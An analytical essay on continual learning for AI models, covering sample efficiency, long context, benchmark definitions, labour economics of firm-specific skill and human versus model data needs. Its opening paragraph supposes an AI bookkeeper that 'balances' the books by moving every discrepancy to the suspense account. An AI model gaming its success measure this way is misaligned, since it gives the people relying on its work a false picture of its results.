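Greenblatt's account of the human advantage matters most in this kind of work. In his comment at Dwarkesh Podcast, he attributed the advantage to two things. One is robust self-verification, the ability to judge correctly whether one has done something well, even while trying hard to get a good mark. Suppose the bookkeeper trains itself by treating balanced books as a sign of success. It could balance them each month by moving every discrepancy to the suspense account, where accountants keep items they cannot yet place, and it would get steadily worse at its job.

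The other is sample efficiency. If the firm finishes 12 jobs between January and June, the bookkeeper can compare its estimates with the actual results only 12 times. A person could learn a lot from one job by finding out what went wrong, for example that a certain foreman counts materials as installed as soon as the lorry delivers them.

Greenblatt thinks both differences are matters of degree and are shrinking. But when a reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, he admitted that little was public. He inferred progress from the companies' strong incentives and from signs that smarter models learn more from each attempt.

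He is probably right that nothing in principle separates the two kinds of learning, but a large enough difference of degree can still keep a model from doing a job. If the bookkeeper needed 1,000 finished jobs to learn to estimate as well as a person, this firm would take about 42 years to supply them. Old records might add about 70 more jobs, if anyone had kept the foremen's monthly reports. Copies at 100 similar firms would together encounter 1,000 jobs in five months. But as with the health agent, pooling would mostly teach the copies general lessons, not which of this firm's foremen to doubt.

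Simulation would not help much either. In *The next paradigm*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that developers can build practice environments for computer use but not for winning court cases or building a business, where results may take months or years and depend on real events.

Another commenter doubted that people learn long tasks mainly through reward, since they also pick up strategies they can put into words. The bookkeeper could write itself a note to take 15 points off the optimistic foreman's figures. Much of the skill would be written in the note, so the model's weights would not need to change. But first the bookkeeper would have to notice the pattern, which takes both abilities that Greenblatt thinks models are short of.

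### Long context and the first day on the job

Nesov separates two things that people call continual learning. One is extremely long context that loses little quality as it grows. The other is a solution to what he calls the "first day on the job" problem, in which a model stays at the level of a capable newcomer. He thought long context was more likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, but that it might add only modest revenue and have even less effect on AGI timelines.

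A long enough context would hold every invoice and email since January, so the bookkeeper would know about the retentions and the fuel. Nesov thinks deep skill at one job would need reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure things a particular copy of a model deals with. Laboratories could also broaden reinforcement learning before release, for instance by rewarding models for predicting ordinary text. He expects this to make models more rounded, but not as good as people at adapting to a specific job.

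The distinction may be less sharp in practice, because a model with all 12 finished jobs in its context might spot the optimistic foreman without any training. How much of the first-day problem remains depends on how well models learn within their context.

### A definition that covers notes and weights

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark published in October, defines the term broadly enough to include both. It describes a learner at stage *n* by its weights θₙ and its stored state *s*ₙ, which includes notes, saved procedures and anything else it keeps outside the weights. Its experience *e*ₙ consists of records of its work and any feedback. An update rule *U*ₙ uses all three to produce the next version of the learner:

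(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

The bookkeeper changes *s* but not θ when it writes its note about retentions, and the provider changes θ when it fine-tunes the bookkeeper on old entries. An update can also change both. All of these count as continual learning if they are meant to improve later work while preserving useful earlier abilities. The benchmark's own tests kept the weights frozen, so only *s* could change, and the best system passed just under half of the levels.

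The equation also helps show why a laboratory could improve one of the seven abilities without changing the others. A bookkeeper that cannot judge its own work has a poorer *e*, because it relies on people for feedback. Sample efficiency is how much improvement *U* gets from a given amount of experience. Pooling adds other copies' experience to *e*. Keeping old abilities is a limit on how *U* may change θ and *s*.

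The benchmark's designers also sort learners into five tiers, largely by who makes the decisions about learning. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent keeps and when it updates. In the second, the agent decides this while it works, and in the third it can do so in an unfamiliar field without people designing a new procedure. In the fourth, it does research on a problem someone else has set, and in the fifth it chooses the problems. The designers think today's Claude Cowork and Codex have the fixed workflows of the lowest tier but show signs of the second. Patel's human editors, who noticed for themselves what was worth learning, would be well into the second tier.

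The definition sets no minimum for how much a learner must improve. An AI bookkeeper that keeps tidy notes and one that learns as fast as a person would both qualify, so an employer could not use the definition to tell which one was on offer.

### When the weights have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, argues that the right method depends on how the model's surroundings change. The model may move to a new kind of work, as the bookkeeper will when it takes on payroll. Or the work may stay the same while particular facts change (a new tax rate takes effect), a trend drifts (the price of timber slowly rises), or the model's own earlier actions affect what it must do next (an invoice the bookkeeper misfiled in March turns up in June).

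The researchers compared eight methods, mostly on a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights. Two rewrote the model's instructions or notes, two compressed its context, and four changed its weights through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

To test how the model learns new kinds of work, they trained it on software tool use, then finance questions, then biology. A method that rewrites the prompt raised the finance score by almost 40%, but lost nearly all the gain during the biology stage. Only a form of fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its previous version finished at or above its starting scores on all three tasks.

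The results were quite different for facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Rewriting the prompt taught the model the most new facts. The fine-tuning method that had done well on new tasks lowered the model's score on facts that had not changed from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. Reinforcement learning taught the model some new facts without the same drop.

Most of this apparent trade-off disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data, in which many of the "changed facts" were only formatting edits. After they removed those edits and gave partial credit for near misses, fine-tuning neither taught the model the new facts nor harmed its knowledge of the old ones. The two methods that train on scored attempts still improved the model's score on the final set of new facts, from 0.17 to about 0.22.

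For slow trends, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 in order and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The same fine-tuning method eventually got about 62% right on later years, while prompt rewriting and reinforcement learning became less accurate on those years. This is weak evidence, because each year had only 50 test reports, and random guessing would get 62% or more of them right about 6% of the time.

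Notes did better when the model had to build on its own actions, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts took the eight-billion-weight model from zero to 40%, so the small model wasn't learning from its own experience.

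The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most settings. This is fair for new skills and weak trends, at least in a model this small, but less convincing for facts, because none of the eight methods looked up individual records in a database. Adding a new tax rate to a single prompt may disturb the other rules in it, but a bookkeeper can keep each rate in its own database row and change one without affecting the others.

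### One missing algorithm

Byrnes thinks a single kind of algorithm is missing. AlphaZero gets all its skill from one algorithm that keeps changing its weights. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he claims that the human brain works in broadly the same way. He does not think any system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

In the comments he adds the example of Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who gets a database of 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. As with the linear algebra textbooks, the entries would make no sense to Grog without years of study.

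*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also describes a single gap, in which models have superhuman memory in their weights and in their context but no pathway between the two. It compares this gap to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories. The comparison fits a model that forgets every conversation, but it also counts against treating continual learning as a single ability, because people with this kind of amnesia can often learn a new physical skill over several days without remembering that they practised it.

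Lampinen thinks the brain also has distinct learning systems, but that they overlap in time, whereas a language model has a hard boundary between its context and its weights. He is undecided whether removing this boundary will take something fundamentally new or whether combining notes, retrieval and training will be enough. *Learning, Fast and Slow* gives some support to combining methods. Its technique improves a model's context and weights together, and models trained this way learned up to three times as much from each example as with reinforcement learning alone, and forgot less.

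The bookkeeper is in a much better position than Grog because it already understands accounting. Most of what it has to learn is local facts and habits, which existing methods can supply one at a time. An algorithm like the brain's would not supply everything on the list, because people cannot merge what they learn with thousands of copies of themselves, and they forget skills that a frozen model keeps.

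If Byrnes is right about the harder parts of the job, the bookkeeper's estimates of unfinished work will stay poor until someone invents the algorithm, and may then improve quickly along with much else. If Greenblatt is right, the estimates will improve gradually as models get better at checking their own work and learn more from each finished job. Either way, the bookkeeper will probably be able to remember every retention well before it can tell which foreman to doubt.

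## How much work depends on learning in the job: evidence from economics

Some of what people learn at work is useful only at one firm, such as which foreman to doubt at a building firm, while skills like accounting are useful at thousands. Economists have studied this difference since the 1960s because it affects who pays for training and what people lose when they change jobs. Their evidence also bears on Patel's claim that workers are valuable mainly for the context they build up. If most of what people learn at work is useful across an occupation, a developer could in principle teach it to a model before release. The model would have to learn the rest at the firm and store it in notes or in its weights.

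### Two theories of what a worker learns at one firm

Gary Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, called training general if it makes a worker more productive at many firms, and specific if it raises productivity more at the firm that provides it. A machinist who learned his trade in the army can use it in a steel works, but a missile operator's training is of little use in civilian jobs. Most training is a mixture of the two, but Becker counted the time that firms spend familiarising new staff with the organisation as specific training.

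For Becker, the distinction determines who pays for training. A firm in a competitive labour market has no reason to pay for general training, since other firms will offer the worker a wage that reflects his new skill, so the trainee pays by accepting a lower wage while he learns. With specific training, the firm loses its investment if the worker leaves, and the worker loses his if the firm dismisses him, so they share the cost and the return. Becker writes the trainee's wage as *W* = *MP*′ − (1 − *a*)*C*, where *MP*′ is what he could have produced without stopping to train, *C* is the cost of training and *a* is the firm's share of the return. Suppose a trainee could have produced £2,500 a month and training costs £400 a month. If the training is general, *a* is 0 and he earns £2,100. If it is specific and the firm collects three quarters of the return, he earns £2,400.

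In Becker's terms, a broadly trained model newly deployed at a firm has general skills but no firm-specific ones, like an experienced worker hired from elsewhere. How much this limits its performance depends on how much of the skill the job requires is firm-specific.

In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, Edward Lazear (2003) suspected that usually only a small part of workers' skills was specific to one firm. He noted that economists always gave the same examples of such skills, such as knowing where the restrooms are or whom to ask to get something done. An academic economist learns some such things about her university, but she learns far more economics from seminars and colleagues. Yet in many wage studies, time with one employer raised pay nearly as much as general work experience did.

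His explanation was that every skill is general but firms need skills in different proportions. His example was a Silicon Valley start-up that made tax software, whose managers needed to know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many firms use each of these skills, but few if any use all three in the same mix. In the simplest version of the theory, a worker with skills *A* and *B* is worth λ*A* + (1 − λ)*B* to a firm that gives *A* a weight of λ. Suppose a manager scores 80 on tax and 20 on programming, and her firm gives tax a weight of 0.8. She is worth 68 there. With the same skills, she would be worth 38 at a firm that gives tax a weight of 0.3.

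The loss from moving is (λ₁ − λ₂)(*A* − *B*), which is zero for someone equally good at both skills. People rarely are, because each skill takes time to learn and they concentrate on what their employer needs. A model that scored 80 on both would be worth 80 to either firm. Lazear's theory is about people, but it is encouraging for frozen models. If long-serving staff are valuable for an unusual combination of common skills, a broadly trained model may have the whole combination on its first day.

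The formula adds the skills together, though, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Other knowledge often can't make up for a lack of local knowledge. For example, knowing more tax law doesn't help a bookkeeper who doesn't know who may approve a payment. Such facts may be a tiny part of what she knows and still be essential to the job, but they are also among the easiest things to write down.

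### Why wages are a poor measure

Economists first tried to measure firm-specific skill by comparing wages. If people with ten years at their firm earn more than equally experienced people who have just arrived, the difference may reflect what they learned there. Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko argued in 1987 that much of this apparent effect came from differences between workers. People who are good at a job, or have found one that suits them, tend to stay, so long-serving staff would earn more even if they had learned nothing at the firm. In 1991, Robert Topel estimated that ten years with one employer raised the typical American man's wage by more than 25%. Altonji and Nicolas Williams later reexamined the data behind both studies and arrived at about 11%.

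In other studies, wages depend more on experience in an occupation or industry than on time at a firm. Lazear cites Derek Neal and Daniel Parent, who found that the effect of time at a firm disappeared once they accounted for industry and occupation. In Kathryn Shaw's earlier work, experience in an occupation had about four times the effect of time at the firm. If wages were a good guide to learning, this would suggest that a developer could teach a model most of what experienced workers know before any employer started using it.

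Pay can rise without any learning, because some employers pay less at first and more later to give staff a reason to work hard, and senior workers may be better at bargaining. People can also learn a great deal without getting a raise. A skill that no other employer wants doesn't improve a worker's outside offers, so the firm may keep much of the gain. *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* describes a survey that asked managers how productive their workers were. Productivity grew faster than wages in the initial period on the job. Managers can misjudge their staff, but their ratings are a more direct measure of productivity than wages are.

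### Windscreens and heart surgery

A better approach is to measure what people produce. Shaw and Lazear (2008), in *Tenure and output*, studied a car-glass company whose installers did most of their work individually, so the company could measure each person's output. Installers produced 53% more after a year than when they started, and their output rose very steeply in the first eight months. Their pay rose much more slowly over the first year and a half, so a study of their wages would have missed most of what they learned.

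Weiss found a similar pattern among newly hired production workers. They improved a great deal in their first few months, but their improvement slowed quickly, with no noticeable gains after six months. Much of this kind of learning is probably useful at other firms too. For example, a windscreen installer who moved to a competitor would work on much the same cars.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, tested whether surgeons' experience at one hospital improves their results at another, using data on heart operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations he had recently done there, but not with the number he had done elsewhere. If practice had improved only his dexterity and judgement, operations at other hospitals should have helped too. Huckman and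 Pisano offered preliminary evidence that the improvement came from familiarity with a particular hospital's resources, which could include its staff and equipment.

Comparing the same surgeon at two hospitals removes many of the differences between good and bad surgeons. Part of the result could still be reverse causation, if hospitals send a surgeon more patients because he does well there. The result also concerns marginal improvements, since a surgeon who starts at a new hospital already has years of general training.

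A later study of 71 heart surgeons, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* (2011), separated experience with the same procedure from experience with related ones. The benefits of same-procedure experience were more closely tied to one hospital, perhaps because a surgeon and a team adapt to each other most closely on the operation they repeat most often.

### What a firm loses when someone dies

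Most jobs produce output that is harder to count than windscreens, so Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied what happens to a firm when a worker dies unexpectedly. They used German social security records to follow about 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees after such a death, and compared them with similar firms where nobody had died. They excluded workers who had a hospital stay or long illness in the previous five years, since their firms might have had time to prepare.

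After a worker died, the remaining staff earned about 0.6% more in the following year and became more likely to stay at the firm. Their pay would not have changed if firms could easily hire someone just as good. Over five years, the remaining workers at a firm together received about €4,241 more, or 13% of what the average deceased worker had earned in a year. The raises went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died, who could presumably take over some of the work. After the death of a manager or a highly skilled specialist, however, wages fell for colleagues in other occupations, which suggests that their work had depended on that person.

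Jäger and colleagues used these changes to estimate that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. Surveys that ask firms about recruitment and training usually find a cost of around one month's pay. The new estimates depend on a model of how firms set wages, and their wide range shows how much the assumptions matter. They also cover far more than lost knowledge, including the search for a replacement and the raises that keep other staff from leaving. A firm using an AI model that learned nothing on the job would not bear all of these costs, so even the lower figure overstates what the model's forgetting would cost the firm.

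The effects were larger where the local labour market offered few people in the dead worker's occupation. Lazear had predicted something similar, reasoning that a worker in a large market is more likely to find a second firm that wants her mix of skills. If the main problem is a shortage of skilled people, a model with the right general skills would help a great deal, since a supplier can run as many copies as customers want. But if the firm mainly misses what the dead worker knew about its customers, a new copy would start without that knowledge, as a new employee would.

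### The cost of always starting again

Engineers and economists often describe improvement through practice with a learning curve:

cost = *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *n* is the number of repetitions so far, *a* is the time the first one takes and *b* sets how fast the time per repetition falls. Each doubling of *n* multiplies that time by 2^(−*b*). If the time falls by 20% with each doubling, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, and *b* is about 0.32. Between the 10th repetition and the 1,000th, *n* grows a hundredfold, and 100^(−0.32) is about 0.23. So a task that takes 100 minutes the 10th time takes about 23 minutes the 1,000th time.

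A worker who began every task as if it were his 10th would always take 100 minutes. By the 1,000th task, he would take more than four times as long as the worker who learns. Between the 10th task and the 1,000th, he would spend about 1,650 hours on work that the other does in about 535.

A better starting level can make up for much of this. Suppose a frozen model always takes 40 minutes per task. The person becomes faster than the model at around the 172nd task, but her total time stays higher until about the 490th. By the 1,000th, she has used 535 hours and the model about 660.

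New model versions can change the comparison again, as they did for Patel's clip-picking. If each release cut the model's time by 30%, four releases would take it from 100 minutes to 24, almost as fast as the experienced worker. At five tasks a day, the worker would need about 200 working days to get from her 10th task to her 1,000th, and then another 1,000 tasks to cut her time by a further 20%.

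Because the curve flattens, imperfect notes could also help a lot. If notes let the model start each task at the level of the 200th repetition, each would take 38 minutes. The model would then get about 80% of the experienced worker's time saving with a fifth of her experience. This calculation assumes that notes can substitute for practice, which is the point in dispute.

The curve is only a rough guide to how individuals learn. It falls indefinitely, while the production workers in Weiss's study stopped improving noticeably after six months. He concluded that their learning could not explain the large savings that come as a factory's cumulative output grows. The rest of the savings presumably come from changes such as better machines and product designs, which a firm keeps when its workers leave. A curve measured for a whole factory is therefore weak evidence of how much any one worker,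 human or artificial, must learn on the job.

Firms also lose some of what they learn. In a study of Lockheed's TriStar airliner, Lanier Benkard estimated that the company kept only about 61% of its production experience from one year to the next. On the curve above, someone whose experience fell from 1,000 repetitions to 610 would work about 17% more slowly. Some models of organisational forgetting imply far faster losses, with almost all the benefit of experience gone by the next quarter. Losses that fast are hard to believe for a person who is still doing the job, but more plausible for an organisation whose staff keep leaving. The realistic alternative to a frozen model is therefore a workforce that also loses some of what it has learned, though rarely all of it at once.

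### Passing on experience in a call centre

Some of the knowledge that workers build up can be recorded and given to newcomers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large business software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. About 1,300 agents received it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. The assistant used one of OpenAI's GPT models to follow each chat and suggest replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents remained responsible for the conversation.

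Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more customer problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most experienced gained little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the assistant learned what the best agents did and passed it on to the others. A machine learning system can find patterns in examples of good and bad work even when nobody can explain the difference. Less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. During software outages, agents still did better without the assistant than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had followed its advice closely. This suggests they had learned from it and were not merely copying its replies.

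The results count against a strong version of Patel's claim that tacit skill cannot be passed on in text. The assistant's on-screen suggestions gave newcomers part of what good agents had learned through practice. But this explains only part of the gain. Agents also wrote more fluent English, particularly those outside the United States, and a language model could have helped with that without any information about the firm. The assistant helped most with relatively rare problems, probably because agents already knew how to handle the common ones.

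The assistant also did not have to discover good practice by itself. Customer support suits this approach because thousands of people handle similar problems in writing, and it is soon clear whether a problem has been solved. A small building firm with one bookkeeper has no such record for an assistant to learn from. Even at the software firm, the best agents increasingly followed the assistant, although its advice slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. If they stop working out their own replies, later versions of the assistant will have less new expertise to learn from.

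### Which jobs have the most to learn, and for whom

In these studies, windscreen installers, production workers and call-centre agents have the steepest learning, and most of it seems to take place within a year. The clearest evidence of learning that stays with one employer comes from heart surgeons. The German results suggest that such learning may also matter for managers and specialists, though they do not separate its effect from that of scarcity. The studies do not show that any of these occupations involves learning that is steep, continues for years and is useful mainly at one firm. Patel's argument would be strongest for a job with all three, such as running a department whose politics take years to understand. But a department head's output cannot be counted the way installed windscreens can, so the lack of evidence may be due to the difficulty of measuring such work.

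A model might also have more or less to learn on the job than a person would. Where reading can replace months of experience, as Amodei argued it does for codebases, human learning curves overstate how much a model has to learn through practice. In other jobs they could understate it. People start work already able to tell when a customer is losing patience or when an instruction makes no sense, so their learning curves don't include acquiring those abilities, and a model that lacked them would have more to learn than a human recruit.

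Some of what looks like a worker's learning may also be learning by the people around her. A surgeon's results at one hospital may improve partly because the nurses have learned how she works. An AI's colleagues could learn its habits in the same way, even if it never learned theirs. They would have to start again when a new version behaved differently.

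## Whether humans really learn from less data

Windscreen installers reach most of an experienced worker's output within months, after a number of jobs that would make a tiny dataset in machine learning. In June 2026 Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people learn from vastly less data than models do, and that laboratories may have made little progress in closing this gap. He calls sample efficiency one definition of intelligence, and thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. If he is right, letting a model update its weights on the job would not be enough, because one employer could never supply all the examples it needs.

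### How large the difference is

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years contain roughly 100,000 waking hours, which gives 200 million words by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference "close to a million fold". The result depends a lot on which figures go into the division:

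| Words by age 18 | Training tokens | Tokens per human word |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 200 million | 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 75,000 |
| 200 million | 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 million | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| 90 million | 100 trillion | 1,100,000 |

A million-fold difference requires 200 trillion tokens under Patel's word count, while the bottom of his range gives a 50,000-fold difference. Companies rarely publish the size of their latest training sets, so outsiders cannot tell which row fits the best current models. Many tokens are only part of a word, and at three quarters of a word per token, each ratio falls by a quarter.

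The last row uses a lower estimate of what children hear. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, while Patel's figure implies 11 million. Five million a year would come to 90 million words by age 18. But the 2 to 7 million range comes from young children, and a teenager who reads a lot could easily exceed it.

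Even a ratio of 50,000 is huge, but it doesn't account for how much was learned from the data. Llama 3 can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Roman history in several languages, which no 18-year-old can do. A fairer test would train a model on as many words as a child encounters and measure how much it learns.

### What a model learns from a child's share of words

BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, has entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A common test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

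*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and a group's combined judgement scores 96%. A model trained on a child-sized corpus therefore gets most of the way to human performance on common grammar, and the trillions of further tokens must mostly contribute other things, such as facts, rare constructions and professional skills.

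The models did much worse on constructions that linguists find interesting because children master them after hearing few examples. A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, and barely beat guessing at recognising correctly formed questions. Training on 50 million words did not help with the questions. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do. Children therefore learn this kind of grammar from less data than these models need.

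The comparison favors the models in some ways and children in others. Many entrants trained on the same text up to ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. The model that scored 86% learned mainly from written text, with less than a fifth of its words coming from transcribed speech. The models, however, could not see what anyone was talking about. Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from replacing encyclopedia articles with speech addressed to children, so simpler input does not seem to explain the children's advantage, at least in a form these models can use.

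The competition also showed that models trained on so little text do not learn reliably in context, a weakness that matters more for work. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report this in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, where they had wanted to test entrants by giving them instructions in the prompt. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanisms needed for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, nobody lives long enough to hear or read that many words, yet a small child can pick up a new game from one demonstration.

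### Evolution, the senses and childhood

A common objection is that evolution has been training us for billions of years, so a newborn resembles a pretrained model more than a network with random weights. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but it is closer to 0.75, because each of its roughly three billion letters is one of four kinds and needs only two bits. Patel's rough estimate for a leading model is five trillion weights, which take up 10,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

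A genome can still improve learning without storing what a person will learn. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the brain's learning process and good loss functions, which determine what the brain tries to get better at. An infant who enjoys faces and surprises will gather more useful experience than one who does not. Rewards for novelty also helped DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari test, including some on which earlier agents had scored almost nothing. But this is consistent with Patel's claim that people have a better way of learning. Evolution may explain why people learn from less data, but that doesn't mean they had more data all along.

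Counting sensory input changes the totals much more. Patel accepts that it might raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had only 100 times as much data as the person. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as there is in 10 trillion tokens of text. He multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries closer to 10 bits a second than 10 bytes, which would reduce the ratio to about seven.

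Patel answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same argument and estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. If the quantity of data mattered, people born blind should be at an enormous disadvantage, and they are not. This is a good reason not to measure learning data by counting bits from the eye, but a weaker reason to dismiss experience beyond text, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks to people about things they are both touching. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words, but he gives no figures, and a child who grows up among fluent signers receives a great deal of language.

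So far, adding images has done little for models trained on small amounts of text. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), combining vision with language learning is still hard for current designs. No entrant that year beat the organisers' own baselines on the track that allowed images.

Patel also uses the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. She has already spent 16 years seeing, moving and riding in cars, so counting only her lessons is unfair. Patel agrees, but says that even if we include those years, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. That is about right for Tesla. Sixteen years contain around 90,000 waking hours, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or 3,700 times the teenager's waking hours.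 Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, which at the same speed is only 75 times her waking hours, but Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

Some of the difference may be due to hardware. The network that steers the car has to fit in the memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. A small network generally needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance.

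Byrnes accepts that 30 hours of lessons and Waymo's training data are not comparable. But he says no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one existed, he thinks companies would already have used it, because it would be far easier than what they do now.

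One critic of the usual comparisons replied that there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing program would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The critic agreed that some ideas for this kind of learning were still missing, and thought the resulting model might be too big for a car's computer. Nobody has tried training such a model. Childhood experience helps explain how a teenager learns to drive so quickly, but developers currently have no method that would use such experience equally well.

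### Hiding what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much of people's speed comes from earlier knowledge. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door, and they gave players no instructions. They then changed how the game looked while keeping its structure the same, and recruited 120 people for each version.

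People finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average. The average rose to 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the ladders, keys and monsters, and to 7.7 when similar blocks also filled every other space on the platforms, so that nothing stood out. In the hardest version, which hid all the visual cues at once, players averaged 20 minutes and 40 deaths, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up on this version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the averages probably leave out some of those who found it hardest.

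The game was too large for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. People solved it in about 3,000 actions, while the program took about 4 million, or roughly 1,300 times as many. With unfamiliar graphics, people needed 6,500 actions and the program still needed about 4 million, which reduced the ratio to about 600. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold in the smaller game, as it did in the larger one, the program would still need over 100 times as many actions. Even then, the players would know that arrow keys move a character and that things fall downwards, so we can't determine from this experiment how much of the remaining difference comes from knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

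Later programs have done much better without the prior experience a human gets in childhood. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, starts with random weights and gets the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. It learns a model of the game, uses it to simulate moves before making them, and repeatedly revisits old experience with its improved model. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. It beat the human score on 15 of the games.

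EfficientZero V2 scored 100 points on Private Eye, a detective game with long stretches between rewards, compared with a human score of nearly 70,000. A player who already knows what a clue or a locked door is for has a great advantage in games like this.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, takes imagined practice further. It learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised only in that simulation. When it was then tested in the real game, it collected diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions. Earlier systems that learned by imitation had used 100 times as much data and done worse. Dreamer 4 also learned most of what actions do when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the player's key presses. Still, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and a new human player would probably need far less.

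Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out when counting how much experience a learner needed. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. If a later version had learned the rules from only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still want to know about the imagined ones. People also practise in their heads, but someone replaying a chess game mentally is mostly not taking in anything new. His objection matters if we want to know whether the brain uses a better algorithm, but an employer with few examples would care much less how many times a model went over them.

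### Whether a bigger model would need less data

Larger models make fewer errors for a given amount of training text, so perhaps people learn from less because their brains are bigger. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells. If each is equivalent to one weight, the brain is about 20 times the size of a five-trillion-weight model. He then uses a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla, to show that size cannot explain the gap:

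*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss on new text, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can increase *N* only by reducing *D*. The best balance is the point at which a 1% increase in either would lower the loss by the same amount:

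α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

The published fit has α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If we call the data penalty 1, the size penalty at the best balance is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, and the two add up to 1.82. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow from 1 to 1.82 without making the loss any worse. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/*D*^0.28, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

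(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. *A*, *B* and *E* drop out, so the answer is the same for every budget. A model 20 times larger, the size of a brain by Patel's count, would need about 4.5 times less data. Both figures are far below 50,000.

Other fits give similar answers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimated both exponents at about 0.353, which makes the factor 7.1. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, in which size and data affect each other, but the same calculation works and gives factors of 7.7 and 2.7 for its two full sets of experiments. If the two exponents were equal, a factor of 50,000 would require them to be about 0.064, and none of these fits has an exponent anywhere near that low.

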